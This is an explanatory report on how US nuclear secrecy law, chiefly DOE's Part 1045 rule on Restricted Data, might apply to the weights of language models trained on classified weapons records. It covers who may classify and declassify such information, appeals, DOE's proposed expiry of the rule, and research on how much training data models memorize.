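# How the Department of Energy's Declassification Process Might Review Neural Network Models

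## Nuclear secrecy law and model weights explained

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Department of Energy (DOE) decides which information about nuclear weapons stays secret. Its trained reviewers compare documents with written guides that list what is classified. DOE also runs the laboratories that design and maintain American nuclear weapons, and those laboratories now want to train artificial intelligence (AI) models on their classified records.

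Suppose a Department of Energy laboratory trains a language model on twenty thousand classified weapons reports. The model's weights are a large file of numbers. A team on an unclassified network hears that the model is good at materials questions and requests a copy of the weights, but not the reports. Reviewers would have to decide whether the file may leave the classified network. They are used to material that a person can read, and a person cannot read model weights.

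### Four categories and three levels

*Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) is the governing rule, usually called Part 1045 after its place in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It binds every person and agency with access to nuclear secrets, not only DOE. Classified information falls into four categories, which differ in legal basis and in who controls them.

| Category | What it covers | Legal basis | Example |
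|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data (RD) | The design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); the use of that material to produce energy | Atomic Energy Act | The design of a warship's reactor |
| Formerly Restricted Data (FRD) | Information, mainly on the military use of nuclear weapons, that DOE and the Department of Defense have jointly moved out of RD | Atomic Energy Act | The number of weapons in the stockpile |
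| Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information (TFNI) | Information on other countries' nuclear programmes that DOE and the Director of National Intelligence have jointly moved out of RD | Atomic Energy Act and Executive Order 13526 | An intelligence report on another country's plutonium production |
| National Security Information (NSI) | Other classified information | Executive Order 13526 | A plan for guarding a store of nuclear material |

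Most of these examples follow the Department of Energy's *Understanding Classification* (2012), a booklet for newly cleared employees, but the TFNI example only illustrates the definition. The RD definition covers "all data" on its subjects except what DOE has declassified or moved to another category. That exception is why a textbook account of a civilian power reactor is not secret.

The name "Formerly Restricted Data" misleads many people, because FRD is still classified. The Departments of Energy and Defense have only agreed that it relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons and that protection similar to that of NSI is enough. Information must be RD before it can become FRD or TFNI, and the pair of agencies that made the change can return it to RD.

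Within a category, information has a level based on the harm an official could reasonably expect from its disclosure. Confidential, the lowest level, is for undue risk to the common defense and security. Secret is for serious damage to national security, and Top Secret is for exceptionally grave damage. In each case, the official must be able to identify or describe the harm. Level and category are separate labels, so "Secret/Restricted Data" means information at the Secret level in the RD category. A Secret intelligence report that is NSI has the same level but is classified under a different law.

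### "Born secret"

NSI becomes classified when an official determines that it needs protection. Under Part 1045, by contrast, new information that fits the RD definition is presumptively classified from the moment it exists, and it keeps that status until the head of DOE's Office of Classification makes an "initial determination" about it. Lawyers and historians call this doctrine "born secret". A physicist who works out a new weapon component in her head, for example, has produced presumptive RD before she writes anything down.

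The definition depends on subject matter and does not mention authorship, so on its face it would cover a weapon design produced by a model as readily as one produced by a person. The presumption has limits. If the head of the office has significant doubt about the need to classify information, that official cannot designate it as RD. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify information that private persons generate without a government contract, and must do so in writing.

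RD is not declassified automatically with age. An NSI document may carry a date or event on which its classification ends, although DOE's booklet still directs employees to have an authorized reviewer confirm the change. Documents containing RD or FRD must either omit the "Declassify On" line or mark it as not applicable, and TFNI is never declassified automatically either. A 1955 design report on a long-retired weapon remains RD unless DOE has declassified the information in it. The laboratory in the example therefore could not make its training collection safe by choosing old reports.

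Publication does not declassify RD either, though DOE may consider declassifying information that someone has disclosed without authority. The open literature may therefore contain information that is still classified, as the Code of Federal Regulations acknowledges. Developers train most language models on text from the open internet, so a model's training data could have included such information before any laboratory worked with the model.

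### What training does to the weights

A neural network is a long calculation. A language model first turns a passage of text into numbers. It then multiplies and adds those numbers, layer after layer, using a second set of numbers, called weights, that stay fixed while the model runs. The last layer gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Large models have many billions of weights. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights fill 140 gigabytes.

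Nobody types the weights in. They start as random values, and training adjusts them. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through the network. At each position the network produces its probabilities for the next word, and the training program compares them with the word that actually follows. It measures the error as a loss, L, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right word. It then changes each weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

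w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as that one weight changes, and η is a small step size. For the sentence "The capital of France is Paris," the loss is about 1.61 if the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. After many such steps, the probability might be 0.9 and the loss about 0.11. The program adjusts a very large number of weights to make "Paris" more likely, without storing the sentence anywhere. The next sentence will change many of the same weights.

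*Fine-tuning* continues the same procedure from weights that pretraining has already set, using a smaller, specialised collection of data. A weapons laboratory could fine-tune a model whose weights are public on its own classified reports. The new file would normally have the same size and layout as the old one, but with slightly different numbers. Anyone with both files could subtract one from the other to get a list of numbers that isolates everything the classified reports had changed.

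A model can read a document during use without any change to its weights. When an analyst pastes a report into a model, or a search tool fetches one for it, the text enters the calculation as input. The model can summarise the report and answer questions about it, but the weights file stays the same, byte for byte. A model that has only read classified reports therefore has the same weights as its maker's copy, unlike a model trained on them. The report's text stays in the computer's working memory until that memory is cleared, and saved conversations, which are ordinary text, may well repeat it.

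Opening the trained file in a text editor would not help a reviewer. The file holds long tables of values such as −0.0127 and 0.0319, each labelled with the layer it belongs to. A search for the name of a weapon would find nothing, even if the model could generate a long discussion of it. What the model has learned about a subject is spread across a great many weights, each of which also affects how it handles unrelated subjects. Researchers can trace some of a network's behaviour to particular parts of it, but only through slow experiments on one question at a time. The practical way to learn what a model can produce is to run it and look at the output. The output sometimes includes passages of the training text, an effect known as memorization.

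### Plans to train on classified data

The clearest evidence that DOE will face this problem comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous DOE agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in its simulation programme, said in *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that NNSA will need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". The article, first published by Sandia National Laboratories and carried by Homeland Security Newswire, describes a prototype model that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore trained by exchanging weights. The project's lead, Siva Rajamanickam, explained that commercial models often answer NNSA's questions poorly because their makers have never had the specialised data.

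The word "retrain" in Hammond's statement matters because each retraining produces a new weights file, and a decision about the previous file would not obviously apply to the new one. A reviewer can examine the final version of a report once, but a laboratory might retrain a model every few months.

NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, described the purpose more broadly in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, an essay for War on the Rocks. He wrote that the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led White House programme of AI for science, will draw on the government's classified datasets. Its aims for the stockpile include better warhead designs and faster production. Drawing on a dataset could mean training a model on it or only letting a model consult it. This distinction matters for weights, and the essay is weaker evidence on it than Hammond's statement.

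The computing infrastructure is arriving too. On 30 June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon Web Services, that is the first authorized to process Secret/Restricted Data across its enterprise. It links the agency's laboratories, plants and other sites, and will support NNSA's work under the Genesis Mission. The announcement lists simulation, digital engineering and data analytics among the cloud's uses, but does not mention training models there. Williams's remarks at an Amazon event that week do suggest where the agency is heading. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reported him saying that the government can no longer set the pace in AI and must keep up with industry, and that the cloud is the way to do so.

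In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defense official, that the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, was discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, models on classified networks had processed classified documents but had not been trained on them. According to *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, The Decoder's summary of the report, a copy of a company's model would be trained on the data in an accredited data center. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials planned to test the method first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

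Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* highlighted a risk that Aalok Mehta, a former policy lead at Google and OpenAI, had raised with the magazine. He was more concerned about the department's own staff than about the public. If everyone there used the same model, people could extract information above their clearance. Moving weights between two classified networks could therefore expose information to people not cleared to see it, even if the weights never reached an unclassified network.

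Both summaries rely on the same magazine report, which relies on one unnamed official for its account of the plan. Later coverage has been about using models rather than training them. The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026) reported that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, to deploy AI on its classified networks. In September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described how the department was replacing Anthropic's models on those networks with other suppliers' models. Neither article reports that training on classified data has begun. The Decoder's examples of such data, surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, would mostly be NSI, over which DOE has no special authority. DOE would have a say if the training data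 included RD, FRD or TFNI.

### Public guidance on weights

The provisions of Part 1045 on defining, classifying, declassifying and marking nuclear information, in the online edition of 9 July 2026, do not mention AI models or weights, but they are broad enough to cover them. The rule separates *information*, meaning facts, data or knowledge, from *matter*, meaning whatever holds or represents it, including electronic data in any form. A weights file is therefore matter, but whether it contains or reveals Restricted Data (RD) is an open question.

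If DOE has answered that question in writing, the answer is probably in a classification guide. The rule requires agencies to limit DOE's guides to people who need them for their work, even when a guide is unclassified. An outsider therefore cannot infer from the published rule that DOE has no position on weights. The three laboratories evidently needed some arrangement for their shared model, because Homeland Security Newswire reports that their managers signed a memorandum covering "weight-transfer protocols". The article does not give the memorandum's terms.

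On 5 October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a Pentagon pilot of AI tools that help officials classify and declassify documents and data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The memo, as reported there, covers AI as an aid to reviewers and does not address the status of a model trained on secrets.

Part 1045 provides an interim answer for the laboratory with the twenty thousand reports. Anyone holding matter that potentially contains RD must mark it as a working paper and, until it is reviewed, protect it at the highest level and category it might contain. On a cautious reading, this rule covers the weights, so they stay on the classified network. The laboratory cannot treat them as a working paper indefinitely, because a working paper containing RD needs a formal review once it leaves the group that made it, goes into permanent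 files, or passes 180 days without a change. The marking instructions are also hard to apply to a weights file, which has no pages, because they call for labels at the top and bottom of every page.

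## Who may classify and declassify Restricted Data

Only the head of DOE's Office of Classification makes the initial determination that new government information is Restricted Data (RD), but that official cannot declassify RD. A more senior DOE director has that power, and for some information DOE cannot act without the Department of Defense. Whose agreement a laboratory would need before releasing a weights file therefore depends on what went into the training data, and on whether the laboratory wants DOE to declassify the information itself or only to find that the file does not contain it.

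### Powers in the Atomic Energy Act

Under the policy in Section 141 of the Atomic Energy Act, the government must control the dissemination and declassification of RD in a way that assures the common defense and security. Section 142 assigns the decisions to "the Commission", meaning the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress abolished in 1974 and whose weapons work later passed to DOE. Section 142(a) requires DOE to determine from time to time which RD it could publish without undue risk to the common defense and security, and then to declassify that data. Once DOE makes that finding, it has no general discretion to keep the data secret. Section 142(b) also requires DOE to review RD and the classification guides continuously.

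Congress requires DOE to share some decisions about RD with other agencies. Under section 142(c), DOE and the Department of Defense jointly decide whether to declassify RD that relates primarily to the military use of nuclear weapons, and the President decides if they disagree. The two departments also jointly decide, under section 142(d), whether to move such data into FRD. Under section 142(e), DOE and the Director of National Intelligence jointly decide whether to move data on foreign programmes into TFNI.

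Neither section mentions the Office of Classification. DOE divided its share of the authority among its officials in a regulation, Part 1045, and could change that division by amending it, but only Congress could take away the Defense Department's share.

### Two directors at DOE

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Director of the Office of Classification decides whether nuclear-related information is RD, sets its level, and issues the guides that reviewers apply. The director can also classify new information in a subject area that DOE has already declassified, unless the information has spread widely in the open literature. An agency that cannot follow a procedure in the regulations can ask the director for an exemption, or for approval of a different procedure that serves the same purpose. A laboratory could use this route to propose another way of marking a weights file, which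 has no pages.

The Director of the Office of Classification makes the initial decision to classify information as RD. The power to declassify it belongs to the Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security, who runs the larger DOE organization that contains the Office of Classification. Both directors apply the same list of criteria.

The rule forbids anyone, including either director, to classify information, or to block its declassification, in order to conceal a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. For example, a laboratory could not keep a model's weights classified just to stop a rival laboratory from learning from them. The same prohibition applies to information that concerns only the physical environment or public or worker health and safety.

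On 10 August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still named both directors in its list of these duties. The list establishes who holds the legal powers, but it may not reflect DOE's current office structure, because a department can reorganize long before it amends a regulation. A reorganization would not necessarily leave the declassification power without a holder, because the rule defines the senior director to include anyone to whom that director's duties are delegated.

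### Declassifying information and declassifying matter

In Part 1045, "declassification" can mean a determination that *information* no longer needs protection or a determination that *matter* no longer contains or reveals classified information. If the senior director decides that the melting point of some alloy is no longer secret, that decision applies to the fact wherever it appears. A reviewer who later finds that the melting point was the only secret in a 1962 report, and cancels the report's markings, has declassified matter, which changes the status of that report but makes no new policy.

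Far more people can declassify matter than information. Designated persons in DOE can declassify matter marked RD or TFNI, as can staff of other agencies, including contractors, to whom the Director of the Office of Classification has delegated the authority. Authorized persons in either DOE or the Department of Defense can declassify matter marked FRD. All of them must base their determinations on classification guides, and none can declassify a fact that a guide lists as classified.

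| Decision | Official | Section of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determine that new information is RD | Director, Office of Classification | 1045.45(c)(4), 1045.70 |
| Set the level of RD or TFNI | Director, Office of Classification | 1045.45(c)(6), 1045.95 |
| Set the level of FRD | Director, Office of Classification, jointly with the Department of Defense | 1045.45(c)(6), 1045.95 |
| Issue classification guides | Director, Office of Classification; jointly with other agencies on shared subjects | 1045.45(c)(11) |
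| Declassify RD or TFNI information | Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security | 1045.45(b)(1), 1045.100(b) |
| Declassify FRD information, or RD primarily about military use | The same director, jointly with the Department of Defense | 1045.45(b)(4), 1045.100(b) |
| Move information from RD to FRD, or back | The same director, jointly with the Department of Defense | 1045.45(b)(2)–(3), 1045.85 |
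| Move information from RD to TFNI, or back | The same director, jointly with the Director of National Intelligence | 1045.45(b)(5)–(6), 1045.85 |
| Classify privately generated information as RD | Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy, in writing | 1045.45(a), 1045.90 |
| Declassify matter marked RD or TFNI | Designated persons in DOE, or others with delegated authority | 1045.155 |
| Declassify matter marked FRD | Authorized persons in DOE or the Department of Defense, or others with delegated authority | 1045.155 |

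The Defense Department joins DOE in moving information into FRD and in declassifying FRD. The Director of National Intelligence joins DOE in moving information into TFNI and in returning it to RD, but DOE alone declassifies TFNI. Information also loses TFNI status when DOE declassifies comparable American RD, without a separate decision about the foreign programme.

### Privately generated information

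A weapons laboratory's model counts as government information even if a contractor runs the laboratory, because the rule covers anything produced by or for the government, or under its control. A company might instead train a model on public text for its own customers, without a government contract. If that model produced a workable weapon component that appears in no published source, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy could classify the design, not the Director of the Office of Classification. Neither the Secretary nor the Deputy Secretary can delegate the task.

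DOE must then announce the decision in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. The notice need not give details, and it must protect national security and the private party's interests. Even a notice that named no company or subject would reveal that DOE had classified something, so the requirement makes it hard for DOE to classify private work in complete secrecy.

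Only a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify the company's information. This fits awkwardly with the presumption that new information within the RD definition is classified until DOE decides otherwise. Part 1045 applies to anyone who generates potential RD, which would include the company, so it is unclear how the company should treat the design in the weeks before a decision. The ambiguity is greater for weights than for a single design, because the company may not know what its model can produce until someone enters the right prompt.

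### Appeals

Nuclear information and NSI are treated most differently when DOE refuses to release a classified record to a member of the public. The requester can ask for a record through *mandatory declassification review*, a procedure under Executive Order 13526 that requires an agency to review a specific record on request. If DOE withholds NSI, the requester can appeal to the Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which presidents have maintained by executive order and through which officials from outside DOE can overrule the department. The requester can also go to the panel if DOE has not decided the appeal within 60 working days.

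The interagency panel does not review decisions on RD, FRD or TFNI. The Director of the Office of Classification issues refusals for RD and TFNI, and the requester has 60 days to appeal to the senior director, whose decision is final. If the Defense Department has withheld FRD, its own appeal authority makes the final decision. NNSA's naval reactors organization handles both refusals and appeals for information on naval nuclear propulsion, so a model trained on submarine reactor designs would involve another official. If a record mixes nuclear information with NSI, the interagency panel can hear an appeal about the NSI portions, but only after someone has deleted the nuclear information.

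DOE does not accept requests for mandatory review of weapon design records that contain no NSI. A requester can still ask for these records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the general law on access to government records. If DOE denies the request, the requester has 90 days to appeal to DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals, although the Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security decides the part of the appeal that concerns classified nuclear information. A requester who loses the appeal can sue under FOIA, so DOE's decision is final only within the executive branch. Judges usually defer to agencies on what is classified.

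Cleared employees can challenge classification decisions through a separate process. An employee who thinks her agency has wrongly classified a set of weights, for example, is "encouraged and expected" under the rule to challenge the decision, and the agency may not retaliate. It must give an initial response within 60 days. If she disagrees with the answer, or has none after 180 days, she can appeal to the Director of the Office of Classification and then to the senior director. Agencies outside DOE can resolve a challenge to RD only if it is about how to apply a guide. If she thinks the guide itself is wrong, they must forward the challenge to the Office of Classification.

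### A model trained on three kinds of secrets

Suppose a laboratory trains one model on three collections, then proposes to publish the weights. The first collection contains reports on the design of a warhead, which are RD. The second records where the United States has deployed its weapons, which is FRD. The third contains intelligence reports on another country's uranium enrichment. Their technical content is TFNI, but they also identify a human source, whose identity is NSI.

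| Training material | Category | Who could declassify the information | Who could find that the weights do not contain or reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead designs | RD | Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security | An authorized person in DOE |
| Deployment records | FRD | The same director and the Department of Defense, jointly | An authorized person in DOE or the Department of Defense |
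| Foreign enrichment | TFNI | Director of Environment, Health, Safety and Security | An authorized person in DOE |
| Identity of the source | NSI | The agency that classified it, under Executive Order 13526 | A reviewer with authority over that agency's information |

DOE would be very unlikely to declassify a warhead design in order to publish a model, so the last column is the realistic route. Its requirements are heavier than they look. A Defense Department reviewer with authority over FRD could clear the deployment records, but would need DOE's delegation to make any determination about the warhead designs in the same file. A DOE reviewer could clear the designs but not the identity of the intelligence source. Reviewers of a report could each black out some paragraphs and pass the rest to the next agency, but weights can't be divided into paragraphs, so every agency would have to be satisfied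 with the entire file.

Combining the collections also makes the model's answers harder to classify. Under the rule, an evaluation of foreign information that relies on American RD is not TFNI unless the agencies have specifically moved it into that category. If an analyst asks how advanced the foreign programme is and the model draws on the American designs to answer, the answer could be RD, even though the analyst asked about another country and expected TFNI. This problem would be much less likely if the model had learned only from the foreign intelligence.

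If the President declassified all NSI about the foreign programme, including the identity of the source, only the last row of the table would be removed. The other three would remain, because Executive Order 13526 leaves RD and FRD to the Atomic Energy Act, and under Part 1045 the declassification of TFNI is not subject to that order or its successors. If the laboratory had a stack of documents, it could publish the newly declassified pages, but it could not publish just the part of the weights that came from them, because training spread what the model learned from all three collections across the same numbers.

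Presidents have some power over nuclear information because they appoint the Secretary of Energy and can dismiss one who refuses to act. Under Section 142(c), the President also decides if DOE and the Defense Department disagree about declassifying RD on military use. By its wording, that provision covers data still in the RD category. The deployment records are already FRD, and for those Part 1045 requires a joint decision but provides no way to resolve a disagreement. Lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution would allow a president to declassify RD without going through DOE. Even if it would, an order limited to NSI would not exercise that power.

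### The proposed expiry date

In 2026 DOE proposed that Part 1045 expire unless officials renew it. The proposal follows Executive Order 14270 of April 2025, which directs several agencies to add expiry dates to regulations they issued under certain energy laws, including the Atomic Energy Act. On 29 May the Department of Energy (2026) published a *direct final rule*, a shortened procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose. The rule covered 28 parts of DOE's regulations. Most would have expired after one year, on 13 July 2027. Part 1045 and six others would have lasted until 13 July 2031, because the Secretary found that they affect DOE's ability to protect its personnel, facilities, materials and information.

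The Secretary or a designee could have extended the expiration date by a written determination, for up to five years at a time and as often as needed. Amending a regulation would not have extended its expiration date. If DOE had added a section on model weights to Part 1045 in 2030, for example, that section would have expired with the rest in July 2031 unless the Secretary or a designee separately extended it. DOE also promised to seek public comment before letting any regulation expire.

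Fourteen state attorneys general objected on 29 June in *Comments on Direct Final Rule Entitled "Zero-Based Regulating"* (2026). They argued that DOE could not treat the change as uncontroversial when the White House's regulatory office had designated it a significant regulatory action. They also argued that DOE had not explained what each regulation did or what would remain in force without it, and that the change was in effect a delayed repeal. They objected to the procedure and reserved the right to comment on individual regulations later.

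DOE withdrew the direct final rule on 9 July, four days before it would have taken effect, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). But the Department of Energy (2026) had published an identical proposed rule on the same day as the direct final rule, and that proposal was still pending in July. It would give Part 1045 five years from the date a final version takes effect, so the 2031 date no longer applies. News coverage since the beginning of August reports no final rule, but this is weak evidence that DOE has not acted, since newspapers seldom cover such notices.

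If Part 1045 did expire, nuclear secrets would stay classified, because the definition of RD, the undue-risk test and the Defense Department's share in decisions are all in the Act. DOE could still instruct its own staff and contractors through internal orders. But every other agency with access to nuclear information would lose the common procedure, including the published rules on who may declassify what. A Defense Department office holding a model trained on RD would still need DOE's approval to release it, but no regulation would identify the official to ask.

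## Do trained weights contain or reveal Restricted Data?

A laboratory that wants to release a model trained on weapon designs will almost certainly have to show that the weights do not contain or reveal Restricted Data (RD). Whether it could show this depends partly on the wording of Part 1045 and partly on what information from training the weights retain.

### Information, matter and "contains or reveals"

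The Code of Federal Regulations distinguishes information from "the medium in which it is contained". The medium is matter, which includes any representation of information, "regardless of physical form or characteristics". It defines *classified matter* as "anything in physical or electronic form that contains or reveals classified information".

Part 1045 does not define "contains" or "reveals", but the word "or" means that either one is enough. In ordinary English, a report contains what its author wrote in it and reveals what a reader can work out from it. Part 1045 uses "reveal" in this wider sense elsewhere, when it presumes that DOE's total inventories of special nuclear material are unclassified as long as they do not reveal the size of the weapons stockpile. A total in kilograms does not state the number of weapons, so this condition makes sense only if "reveal" includes letting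 a reader calculate that number.

The rule also covers classified information that changes form. It describes a *source document* as classified matter whose information someone has "incorporated, paraphrased, restated, or generated in new form" in new matter. A summary can therefore be classified because of the report it is based on, even if the two share no sentences.

### Two routes for a model

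The two meanings of declassification, one for information and one for matter, give a laboratory two different routes to releasing its weights.

On the first route, DOE declassifies the facts. Suppose a laboratory trained a model only on classified measurements of one alloy, and DOE later declassified those measurements. Nobody would need to find out what the model had memorized, because everything it was trained on would be unclassified. This route is much less useful for the laboratory with twenty thousand weapons reports. Those reports contain thousands of facts, and if even one of them stays classified, somebody still has to find out whether the weights contain or reveal it.

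On the second route, the facts stay classified, and a reviewer determines that the file does not contain or reveal them. If the file does contain them, someone would first have to remove them by changing the weights. Methods called unlearning are meant to do this.

Declassifying matter means finding that it "no longer contains or reveals classified information", which implies that it was once classified. If training never put any RD into the weights, the file was unclassified from the start and there is nothing to declassify. The laboratory marked it as a precaution until someone could review it. A laboratory that says it removed RD from a file is therefore asking for a different decision from one that says the file never contained any, even if the two files are equally safe.

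### The argument for classifying the weights

The case for treating the weights as classified has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A weights file is matter.
2. Matter that contains or reveals RD is classified.
3. Training a model on RD leaves RD that someone can recover from its weights.
4. Therefore, the weights of a model trained on RD are classified.

A weights file is electronic data in storage, which the definition of matter covers whether or not a person can read it. The definition of classified matter is even broader, because it applies to "anything" in electronic form. It would therefore be a weak objection to the first premise to say that weights are part of a machine for producing text, not a representation of anything.

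The second premise nearly restates the rule, but the rule doesn't specify how much effort extracting a secret can take before a model no longer counts as revealing it. Anyone might be able to get a secret from one model by asking, while getting it from another might take a foreign intelligence service a year and a great deal of computing. Under a literal reading, both models reveal the secret. Having no limit on effort would be absurd, though, because the rule would then cover a good library, from which enough physicists could work out secrets that none of the books states. Reviewers seldom face this question with documents, because a cleared reader can usually read a page with little effort.

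The third premise is the hardest because it concerns what happens inside a particular network. It could be true of one model and false of another trained on the same reports with a different method.

### Five test cases

Nobody can read a model's weights directly, but that is a poor argument for releasing them. An encrypted RD report is also unreadable. It still contains the report, since the right key restores every word, but it reveals nothing to a person without the key. Agencies already rely on this distinction when they send classified data across unclassified networks using encryption that the National Security Agency has approved. No key protects a weights file, so anyone who obtains it can load it into widely available software and start asking the model questions.

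Suppose a physicist has 200 classified measurements of a metal's density at the pressures of a nuclear explosion. She fits a five-coefficient curve to them and deletes the measurements. None of the 200 readings appears in the coefficients, but anyone with her formula can calculate the density at a given pressure to within about 1%. Part 1045 presumes that material properties under such conditions are RD if they are mainly useful for weapons work. The coefficients describe those properties, so they would be RD too.

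A neural network is also a fitted formula, with billions of coefficients instead of five. Calling its weights "only statistics" does not settle whether they reveal Restricted Data, because the five coefficients are only statistics too. One difference is that a stranger would learn nothing from the five numbers without a label saying which metal and formula they belonged to, but a language model needs no separate label because a user can name the metal in the question.

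The third case is the easiest. If the laboratory's twenty thousand reports average 100 pages, the model was trained on two million pages. Suppose it reproduces just one classified page when a user types that page's first line. On any reasonable reading, the weights contain that page, so the whole weights file is classified.

A model that has learned only a general tendency is much harder to judge. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a public model on its reports. When asked to suggest a metal for a hot, corrosive environment, the public model names a certain alloy one time in ten, while the fine-tuned model names it six times in ten. The change reveals nothing secret if the laboratory's use of that alloy is unclassified, but if the alloy's use in a weapon is classified, the change is a strong hint of that use, particularly to someone who can compare the two models. Part 1045 sets no threshold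 for how strong a hint must be before it reveals something. Other tendencies, such as formatting answers like a laboratory report, would be harmless.

In the last case, a model trained only on published physics correctly calculates a classified value. The third premise does not apply, because the training data contained no RD. The printed answer could still be RD, whatever its source. The status of the weights is less clear. On one reading, they reveal every secret the model can work out. On another, they contain only a method, as a pocket calculator contains a way to do sums rather than all the answers. A reviewer who took the second view would classify the answer but not the weights.

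The second reading is more practical, since the first could also make ordinary simulation software classified. But the second becomes less convincing as the model does more of the design work. A calculator helps only someone who already knows which sum to do, whereas a capable model might answer one plain question with a design that would otherwise need a team of specialists.

### How much a model can memorize

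Researchers test for memorization in two main ways. In an extraction test, they give the model the beginning of a training passage and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. In a compression test, they measure how much shorter a passage becomes when they use the model to compress it. A large reduction means the model holds information about the passage.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, took the second approach. They defined the memorization of a text x roughly as

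mem(x) = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

Here H is the number of bits needed to write down x, θ is a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language, and θ̂ is the model under test. For example, if a passage takes 700 bits with the reference model alone and 100 bits with both models, the tested model holds 600 bits about that passage that general knowledge would not supply.

To find the most that a model could hold, the researchers trained small networks on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. Each sequence had 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. The amount the networks memorized rose as the researchers added sequences, then levelled off at about 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter (here, one weight). Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16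 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

If each parameter stores 3.6 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. A 100-page report takes up about 0.3 megabytes as plain text, so the model could hold roughly 12,000 uncompressed reports. Ordinary English compresses well, so the laboratory's collection of 20,000 reports might fit into less than 1 gigabyte.

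This calculation extrapolates the 3.6-bit estimate from networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters to a model with 8 billion, which is at least 400 times larger. Other studies have found lower values. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the estimate with an earlier one of about 2 bits per parameter, which Allen-Zhu and Li found by training models on made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to data with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter across 96 training runs.

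| Study | What the models had to store | Bits per parameter | Capacity at 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences | 3.5–3.6 | About 3.6 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Made-up facts | About 2 | About 2 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | About 0.8 | About 0.8 GB |

Even the lowest estimate of capacity leaves room for more than 2,000 uncompressed reports, so a laboratory cannot argue that its model is too small to contain a classified page. But capacity does not show what a model has stored, because a model of the same size trained only on recipes would have the same capacity.

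### Which text a model keeps

Whether trained weights contain Restricted Data depends heavily on how large the training collection is compared with the model. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its capacity of 28.8 billion bits averages about 0.002 bits per token, far too little to store a sentence. But models do not divide their capacity equally, and text that appears many times in the training data is more likely to be memorized. A weapons laboratory's archive is probably full of drafts, revisions and reports that copy paragraphs from earlier reports.

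Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. When the training set was very small, a model given the first 32 tokens of a training passage always reproduced the rest. This extraction rate fell as the training set grew, until it almost matched the rate for passages the model had never seen. They concluded that with large deduplicated training sets, successful extraction came from generalization, meaning that the model had learned patterns that let it predict text it had not memorized.

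The laboratory's collection would contain about 1.5 billion tokens, or roughly 0.2 for each parameter of an 8-billion-parameter model. The public model in the example was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Fine-tuning on classified reports therefore looks more like training on the small datasets, where memorization was common. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers trained their models from scratch, while a laboratory would start from a model whose capacity might already be full.

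*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) more directly studied a common form of fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a small set of additional weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leaves the original model unchanged. According to the paper, an adapter on a public model with 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.00 bits for each of the adapter's own parameters and may be able to store more. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 2.5 megabytes, the uncompressed text of about eight reports. If a laboratory keeps the adapter in a separate file, the original model's weights remain identical to the public ones, so only the adapter could hold anything that training on the classified reports added.

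Some of the smaller models in the same study scored zero on the largest dataset, but a zero on a memorization test does not prove that training left no trace. The measure counted a random sequence only if the trained model could describe it in fewer than 704 bits. On one model, training cut the average description of unseen random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840. Like the model that had learned only a tendency, this adapter had learned the general statistics of the data without memorizing any sequence well enough to count.

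A model can also reveal whether a text was in its training data, even when the text cannot be extracted from it. In a *membership inference* test, the tester guesses this from how well the model predicts the text. Morris and colleagues found cases where these guesses scored 0.97 (random guessing scores 0.5), although they could not extract any of the text. Their formula predicts that such tests will do no better than chance, on average, for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter. The laboratory's fine-tuning collection has far fewer tokens per parameter than that.

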